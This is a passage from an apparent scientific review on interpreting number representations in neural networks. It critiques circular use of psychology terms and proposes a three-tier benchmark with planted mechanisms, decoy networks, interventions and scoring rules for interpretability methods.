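Nasr and colleagues start from the premise that humans and animals have an innate number sense, so the visual system must contain mechanisms for number. They find units in a network that resemble cells in monkeys, and this resemblance is much of their evidence that the units represent number. Papers on animals in turn cite the networks. *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, a study of newly hatched chicks, mentions number-tuned units in networks when discussing whether such selectivity is innate, but adds that hardwiring "appears difficult to prove". Lorenzi and colleagues use network results to argue that a summation code may be more general than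 cells with preferred numbers.

Researchers reason in a circle when they use a network as evidence for a theory of the number sense and then use that theory to justify the analysis that found that the network represents number. Each step is legitimate by itself. In a benchmark, an interpretability method might report units with preferred numbers and score well because monkeys have neurons with preferred numbers. If the only evidence that the network has such units came from a similar analysis, the score would show that the two analyses agree, but not that either is correct.

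Researchers also use the same kind of finding to support opposing theories. Zorzi and Testolin use networks to argue that number sense emerges from a system's structure and general learning, without a dedicated system. Others see number units in untrained networks as support for an innate ability. A network that develops number-like behaviour without a dedicated system shows that the behaviour doesn't require one, but not that brains lack one.

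A study can avoid circular reasoning by using a network to make a new prediction about people that could prove false. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023) did this with AlexNet in *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*. They scored photographs by how well the objects in them matched the categories that the network had learned. A readout of the network's activity compared numbers more accurately in photographs with high scores, so the researchers predicted that people would too. They briefly showed people pairs of these photographs and asked which contained more items. People were more accurate with the high-scoring photographs at most of the tested differences of three or more items.

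The result is tentative, since the researchers kept data from only 12 of 17 participants and did not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons. High-scoring photographs may also contain clearer objects, which would help almost any observer. But the prediction could have failed, and it was tested on people rather than through another analysis of the network.

Cho and colleagues instead started with research on children and applied it to networks. In that research, which covered ages three to nine, younger children performed near chance when count and proportion conflicted, and older children did better. The network also improved with training, which was not guaranteed, since simpler tests had shown little difference. The parallel with childhood is limited, however, because number and proportion also became more separate in networks that learned from photographs without labels and in networks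 trained on structured synthetic images. The change therefore does not depend on experience resembling a child's.

### What borrowed terms are good for

Researchers still have good reasons to borrow from psychology. The conflict task and the controls for size and spacing came from experiments on people and animals. Even apparent defects in human performance, such as ratio-dependent errors, may be worth reproducing, because they could be symptoms of something essential to how people learn about number. Borrowed ideas can also suggest mechanisms to look for. For instance, the parietal region associated with number is also involved in tracking objects, so a general ability to track objects might underlie both exact judgements of small sets and estimates of large ones. Researchers could test this idea by limiting how many objects a network can follow at once.

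Borrowing terms from psychology can also lead researchers to ask in what order a network's abilities appear. Testolin, Zou and McClelland tried to make training resemble development by adjusting all layers after every image instead of finishing one layer before starting the next. The networks could discriminate numbers to some extent before training and then improved gradually, as children do. The time scale is harder to match. Each network saw 2.8 million images, which the researchers equate to about 300 a day for 25 years. A network reached a Weber fraction of 0.4 after about 1.5 million images, or almost 14 years at that rate, whereas children reach it at about age four. The rate is a rough assumption, but the comparison shows that a similar learning curve doesn't establish a similar amount of learning.

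Wang and Varma tested ResNet-50 after each of 90 passes through a large set of photographs. For geometry, they compared it with people aged 6 to 51, treating two passes as one year. The network's overall accuracy had a correlation of 0.50 with people's, but two rising curves will usually be correlated. People improved on all seven types of geometrical concept, while the network improved on only four.

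For number, Wang and Varma compared the network with the general finding that distance, size and ratio effects sharpen with age, not with measurements from children. They assumed that the less similar the network's activity for two numbers, the faster a person would compare them. By the end of training, similarity correlated at 0.80 with distance (ignoring the sign) and 0.32 with average size. They considered the size effect weak because they expected a value close to 1.

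That expectation was too high. If similarity fell linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between two numbers, its correlation across the 36 pairs of different numbers from one to nine would be 0.85 with distance and only 0.42 with average size. An evenly spaced number line would give correlations of 1 and 0. The network's results are therefore closer to a logarithmic number line than Wang and Varma realised.

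The distance and ratio effects may not be specific to number. In one set of pictures, the total area of the dots was constant, so each dot shrank in proportion as the number rose, and a representation of dot size would produce the same effects. The effects also appeared when area varied, which makes this explanation less likely, but they were weakest in the most natural pictures.

Strock and colleagues could not test whether a network learns number skills in the order seen in children, because they set the order themselves. They taught it to compare dots, then to connect dots with numerals, and finally to compare numerals. After the network learned to compare dots directly with numerals, it got 82 per cent of comparisons between numerals right before practising any. When it instead learned to give dots and numerals the same labels, it got 59 per cent right. Researchers could test whether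 children also benefit more from comparing than from labelling.

### When is a borrowed term earned?

A term from psychology is justified for a network when the network passes tests of what the term implies beyond a description of one curve. These tests differ from term to term.

| Term | Tests that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Number sense | The network's own output depends on number, and continues to do so when size, spacing and the type of object change |
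| Number neuron | The unit's response peaks within the tested range, appearance has little effect on it, and altering it changes the network's own answers as predicted |
| Subitizing | Accuracy drops more sharply near four than the ratios predict, even with all numbers equally common in training, and the accurate range shrinks when pictures are degraded |
| Mental number line | Numbers keep their order and spacing across different kinds of picture, and moving the activity along the line changes the answer by a predictable amount |

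Researchers should specify these predictions before they see the results and run the same analysis on an untrained network. An untrained network may pass some of the tests, which would show that the property doesn't require training and so isn't evidence of what the network learned. Until a network has passed, a plainer description such as "a unit whose average response peaks at four dots" is safer because it describes the measurement.

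## How could a fair test be built?

No such benchmark exists yet, so this section proposes one, built mostly from parts that researchers have published for other purposes. Its three tiers differ in what the testers know beforehand. In tier one, the testers built the number mechanism into the network themselves, so they can check every step of an explanation. In tier two, the network learned to handle number by itself. The testers know the correct count, and interventions have ruled out some mechanisms but not all. In tier three, a researcher uses the interpretability method to predict how a network will behave in tests devised for animals and infants, and the testers score only the predictions.

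### Two units that compute number exactly

A network with two units shows what the test has to guard against. Unit A holds the base-2 logarithm of the items' total area, and unit B holds the base-2 logarithm of the area of one item. The output is A − B. Total area divided by item area is the number of items, so the output is always the exact logarithm of the number. (The relation follows from formulas for dot displays that Park and Huber (2022) list alongside their model of number perception.)

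Eight items of size 2 have a total area of 16. They give (4, 1) and an output of 3, which means eight. Four items of size 4 also have a total area of 16, but they give (4, 2) and an output of 2, which means four.

If every item in the test images has size 2, A rises by one whenever the number of items doubles and B stays constant, so A looks like a number unit. If the total area is always 16, B falls by one whenever the number doubles and A stays constant, so B looks like a number unit. When size and area both vary, neither unit is selective for number. The results of three other methods depend on the images in the same way.

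| Method | Item size always 2 | Total area always 16 | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting units | A is a number unit | B is a number unit | No number units |
| Probe | Number can be read from A | Number can be read from B | Number can be read from A − B |
| Setting one unit to its average | Only A matters | Only B matters | Both matter |
| Swapping one unit | A carries number | B carries number | Neither carries number |

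A cruder ablation sets B to zero, so the network computes its output as if every item had size 1. Both displays then give an output of 4, which corresponds to sixteen items, and the output no longer distinguishes them. The answer evidently depends on B, although B does not represent number.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces the first display's difference, A − B, with the second display's and keeps the first display's sum, A + B. The first display has a difference of 3 and a sum of 5. Inserting the second display's difference of 2 gives (3.5, 1.5) and the correct output, 2. Four items of size 2.83 would produce exactly this state, so the intervention keeps the network in a natural state. The sum is the logarithm of what DeWind and colleagues call size, so the swap changes number and holds size constant, much as an experimenter would when drawing the dots.

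Swapping B alone between these two displays would also give 2, but only because their total areas are equal. If the source is instead a display of sixteen items of size 4, which gives (6, 2), the output for the first display should change to 4. Swapping the difference gives 4, while swapping A alone gives 5 and swapping B alone gives 2. The test therefore needs pairs of images that differ in both total area and item size.

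Even with good images, the four methods perform differently. Unit selection correctly finds that no single unit carries number, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't represent number. The probe finds the right direction but doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose a decoy network has the same two units but outputs A − 1, which ignores B and is correct whenever the items have size 2. A probe would still recover number from A − B as accurately in the decoy as in the real network.

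Ablation distinguishes the two networks, because setting B to its average changes the real network's answers but not the decoy's. However, it doesn't show where number is represented. Swapping the difference shows this and also distinguishes the networks. In the decoy, swapping the difference from four items into eight gives 2.5 instead of 2 on a base-2 log scale, or about 5.7 items instead of four.

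None of these results identifies the subtraction, so the researcher has to edit the units one at a time and find that raising A by one doubles the answer and raising B by one halves it.

### Tier one: planted mechanisms

Every network in tier one takes an image of dots and outputs the number of dots. The networks are equally accurate but differ in the mechanism the testers have planted.

| Planted mechanism | How it arrives at seven | An intervention that identifies it |
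|---|---|---|
| Normalise and sum | Scales the signal from each dot to the same strength, then adds the signals | Without the scaling, large dots count for more than small ones |
| Tuned detectors | Feeds the total to detectors that each prefer one number, and picks the most active | Silencing the detector for seven spoils answers for seven but not for three |
| Sequential counter | Visits the dots one at a time and adds one at each visit | Stopping after four visits gives four |

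The detectors need a total as input, so the first two mechanisms can share their early stages. A method that examines only those stages could not tell the two mechanisms apart.

Testers could build such networks by hand, like the models of number perception described earlier, but hand-built networks are unusually tidy. The training procedure behind *InterpBench* produces more realistic ones. Gupta and colleagues used it only with whole attention heads and MLPs, but they suggest subspaces as a next step. To build a counter, testers would assign the running count to a randomly chosen subspace so that no single unit carries it. They would then train the network with the *InterpBench* penalties for wrong answers and for swaps that do not have the intended effect.

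After training, the testers should swap each part that has no assigned role and measure how often the answer changes, then repeat the check with averages and zeros. The published networks usually took one to eight hours each to train on a single graphics card, so training dozens of small ones would be feasible.

A researcher using the method under test then names one of the three mechanisms or answers "none of these". Suppose there are 40 networks, ten with each mechanism and ten with none of them. A researcher guessing at random would get about ten right, and would get 16 or more right less than 3 per cent of the time.

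A fair test should require more of an interpretability tool than beating random guesses, because a model's answers alone may reveal its mechanism. Park and Huber's normalise-and-sum model gave a total up to 5.9 per cent lower when the dots had mixed sizes. According to Park and Huber, Dehaene and Changeux's model, which passes its total to tuned detectors, responds only to number. A researcher could therefore tell the two models apart without looking inside either. *Pando* offers a way to control for this by showing every participant the same record of inputs and outputs and giving some of them the tool's results as well. The tool's score is the improvement those results bring.

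### Tier two: networks that learned to count

The recurrent networks and small transformers of Grant and colleagues suit tier two. The answer key for these models would partly be a list of exclusions. For the small transformers, the key can exclude a running count, based on both an intervention and a mathematical proof. For recurrent networks that saw different tokens in the two phases, it can require a count spread over many units. No intervention on a program's variables can distinguish an ordinary counter from one that also adds one and subtracts it again at every step. Grant and colleagues treat programs that can't be distinguished this way as the same, and the key should too.

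But interchange interventions supplied much of this key, which gives an advantage to methods that rely on them. To reduce the advantage, the testers can score each explanation on interventions that nobody has yet tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides a suitable framework. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which has to answer questions such as "what will the output be if we set this activation to that value?" The error of an explanation e is

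L(e) = average over questions q of D(actual response to q, response predicted by e),

where D measures how far apart two responses are. If every question is a swap and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, L is simply one minus the interchange accuracy.

In the two-unit network, the explanation "A carries number" predicts that raising B by one will not change the output. The output falls by one, so the explanation scores lower. Testers can check this by running the intervention, without having to agree on the mechanism.

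If the set of questions is too narrow, several incompatible explanations can score perfectly, as A and A − B do when the items are always the same size. The testers should mix swaps, removals and new inputs, and draw the questions only after the researchers have submitted their explanations. For the counting networks, new inputs could include the four numbers that Grant and colleagues left out of training, as well as sequences of more than 20 items.

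### Tier three: predictions about behaviour

In tier three, the testers use research on animals and infants to choose their questions. They get the answers from the network's own behaviour, which they measure after the predictions are submitted. A method gets no credit for the claim that a network has an approximate number system, however well established that system is in monkeys.

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues have already run half of such a test by measuring the weights that people and networks gave to number, size and spacing. In tier three, researchers would use the method to predict these weights from the network's internal activity before anyone ran the task. Their predictions would have to be closer than those made by assuming that the network has the same weights as the average adult. Otherwise, looking inside the network would add nothing to what psychologists could have guessed.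 People's accuracy in this study ranged from 69 to 91 per cent, so a benchmark should use the whole range of human results, not just the average.

Illusions are a better test than ratio effects, which nearly any system that compares numbers will show. In Park and Huber's model, the total was about 6 per cent lower for irregularly spaced dots than for regular ones, and 3 per cent lower for grouped dots. Without the normalising step, these illusions disappeared or reversed. A researcher who claims to have found normalisation in a trained network should therefore predict that the network will underestimate the number of dots in such images, and the claim loses support if it does not.

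Researchers could give networks that process video a version of the cracker test, in which infants lose track of more than three hidden objects. A network might keep track of ten, unlike infants, but that result would not count against an interpretability method that had predicted it.

### Pictures and controls

All three tiers need images in which number varies separately from other quantities. GeNEsIS, a free program described in *Towards a standardization of non-symbolic numerical experiments* (Zanon, Potrich and colleagues, 2021), can make them. It can fix one measure of how the items are spread out (the average distance between them, their density or the area they span) together with one measure of the items themselves (radius, total perimeter or total area). The program generates random arrangements, discards those that break the chosen limits, and records the measurements of the rest.

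No program can generate images in which number varies and every other visual property stays constant. Doubling the number of equal dots while keeping their total area constant raises their total perimeter by 41 per cent, so a probe trained on such images could be detecting perimeter instead of number. A fair test can combine several kinds of image, or vary number, size and spacing independently, as DeWind and colleagues do. The benchmark of Fu and colleagues includes several such kinds of image and gives each object's position.

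| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Untrained copies of the network | Findings that come from the network's design or from the analysis |
| A decoy that uses only area | Mistaking area for number |
| Kinds of image kept back until the end | Explanations that fit only the images used to find them |
| Conflict trials, in which two quantities favour opposite answers | Quantities that look separate only because they usually agree |
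| Enough images | Units that pass because the test missed their response to appearance |
| Removing a random subspace of the same size | Damage that any removal would cause |
| Predictions fixed in advance | Explanations adjusted to fit the results |
| Limits on the alignment map | Maps that do the computation themselves |

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The equivalent check for a network is to run the whole analysis on copies with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, because if the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers at a time to find which part of the network a result depends on.

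Removing the normalising step from Park and Huber's model creates a decoy with almost no extra work. Without that step, the model's total response depends equally on number and size and hardly at all on spacing, just as total area does. With it, number has about nine times as much effect as size. A method that gives the same explanation for both versions has not found the step that causes this change.

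*Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* offers three conditions that could supply held-out images (constant dot size, constant total area and constant circumference), each with solid or outlined shapes. Researchers could develop their explanations on solid shapes and test them on outlined shapes only at the end. Zhang and Wu found that a much smaller change, making the dots vary more in size, can also be revealing.

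The number of images needed depends on what the researcher wants to show. Suppose a unit's responses to images of the same kind have a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher wants to show that changing the type of image shifts its average response by less than 0.2. If the set for each type has seven images of each of 16 numbers, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two sets is 0.26, so even a measured difference of zero would not rule out a shift of 0.2. With 80 images of each number, the margin is 0.08.

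Removing a random subspace is a useful control for any subspace removal. Cho and colleagues used this control when they removed the number or proportion subspace, so they could separate the effect of losing that quantity from the effect of losing any directions.

### How flexible may the map be?

The decoy with output A − 1 also shows why alignment maps need limits. A general linear map can read A − B from the source image and insert the value by changing A alone. Applied to the two original displays, it turns (4, 1) into (3, 1), so the decoy outputs 2, as if it used number. A rotation cannot do this, because swapping along any single direction would lower A by at most a half.

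This is a small case of the parasite features that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in language models. It fails when the target image has items of a different size. Inserting the value for eight items into the display of four items of size 4 gives (5, 2), and the decoy outputs sixteen.

Allowing only rotations is a sensible default, but it doesn't fully prevent parasite features, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can create them too, under stricter conditions. Forbidding all other maps would also be unfair, since a network may store its variables in directions that are not at right angles. A better rule is to allow a more flexible map if researchers also fit it to the decoy and the untrained copies, with the same amount of data, and test it on new kinds of image. Only the accuracy beyond what the map achieves on the decoy and the untrained copies would count.

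Sutter, Yao and colleagues also describe a check that needs no decoy. They moved a model's activity to many points across the subspace and recorded the output at each. For a genuine grammatical variable, the activity from ordinary sentences lay in the regions that produced those sentences' outputs. For the parasite features, the activity from all the sentences lay in a region where the output did not change, and the regions that changed it were ones that no ordinary sentence reached.

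### Scoring partial success

Barez and colleagues list fair comparison of methods with different goals as an open problem. One answer is to give each method separate marks, instead of a single total, for identifying the variable, finding where it is, showing that the network uses it and describing the steps. The mark would be left blank for any claim the method doesn't make. A probe could then earn full marks for location without anyone mistaking it for an account of the mechanism.

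Location can earn partial credit, but the scale has to allow for chance. Let θ be the angle between the reported direction and the true one, and d the number of dimensions. The value of cos²θ is 1 for a perfect match and averages 1/d for random directions, so a fair score is

(cos²θ − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

If a method reports unit A as the direction in the two-unit network, its answer is 45 degrees from the true direction and cos²θ is 0.5. A random direction in two dimensions also averages 0.5, so the corrected score is 0. In a network with 128 dimensions, the same angle would give a corrected score of about 0.5, because a random direction would very rarely come that close.

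When a method returns a list of components, the testers can measure what share of the planted parts it found and what share of its list is correct. They should compare lists of equal length, as Geng and colleagues did for circuits, and write the answer key in the same format as the lists. Decoy networks, which have no planted mechanism, need a separate score. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a benchmark for methods that audit language models, counts every reported effect as a false positive when none has been planted. Number mechanisms reported in the decoys would be false positives too.

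Sometimes the evidence will fit two mechanisms equally well, and a researcher who names both should be able to get partial credit. If a researcher names k of the four options in tier one and the right one is among them, the score could be 1/k. Naming all four would then earn a quarter of a mark, the same as the average score from picking one at random.

Scores also need margins of error based on the number of networks. A thousand swaps in one network show how reliably a method describes that network, but give little evidence about other networks. Grant and colleagues trained five copies for each condition, which is a reasonable minimum.

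### What would count against a method

A method would do worst if it found a number mechanism in decoys and untrained networks about as often as in networks that have one. Success on other tests could not make up for this, because nobody could tell the method's correct findings from its false ones. It would be almost as bad if the method's explanation changed with the type of image while the network stayed the same, as happens with all four methods in the first two columns of the table for the two-unit network. A method would also fail if it predicted the effects of new interventions no better than someone who had seen only the network's answers.

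Many current methods might do badly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, on whether their claims can be proved wrong, reproduced and used to predict behaviour. None clearly meets all three criteria.

Failure in tier one would usually be more informative than success, since a method that cannot recover a simple planted mechanism is unlikely to recover a complicated natural one. Sparse autoencoders are a possible exception. Gupta and colleagues did not test them on *InterpBench* because its networks perform one task each and have too few features for the results to mean much. To test such methods fairly, researchers would have to plant the number mechanism in a larger network that also performs other tasks, such as naming the shapes and colours of the dots.
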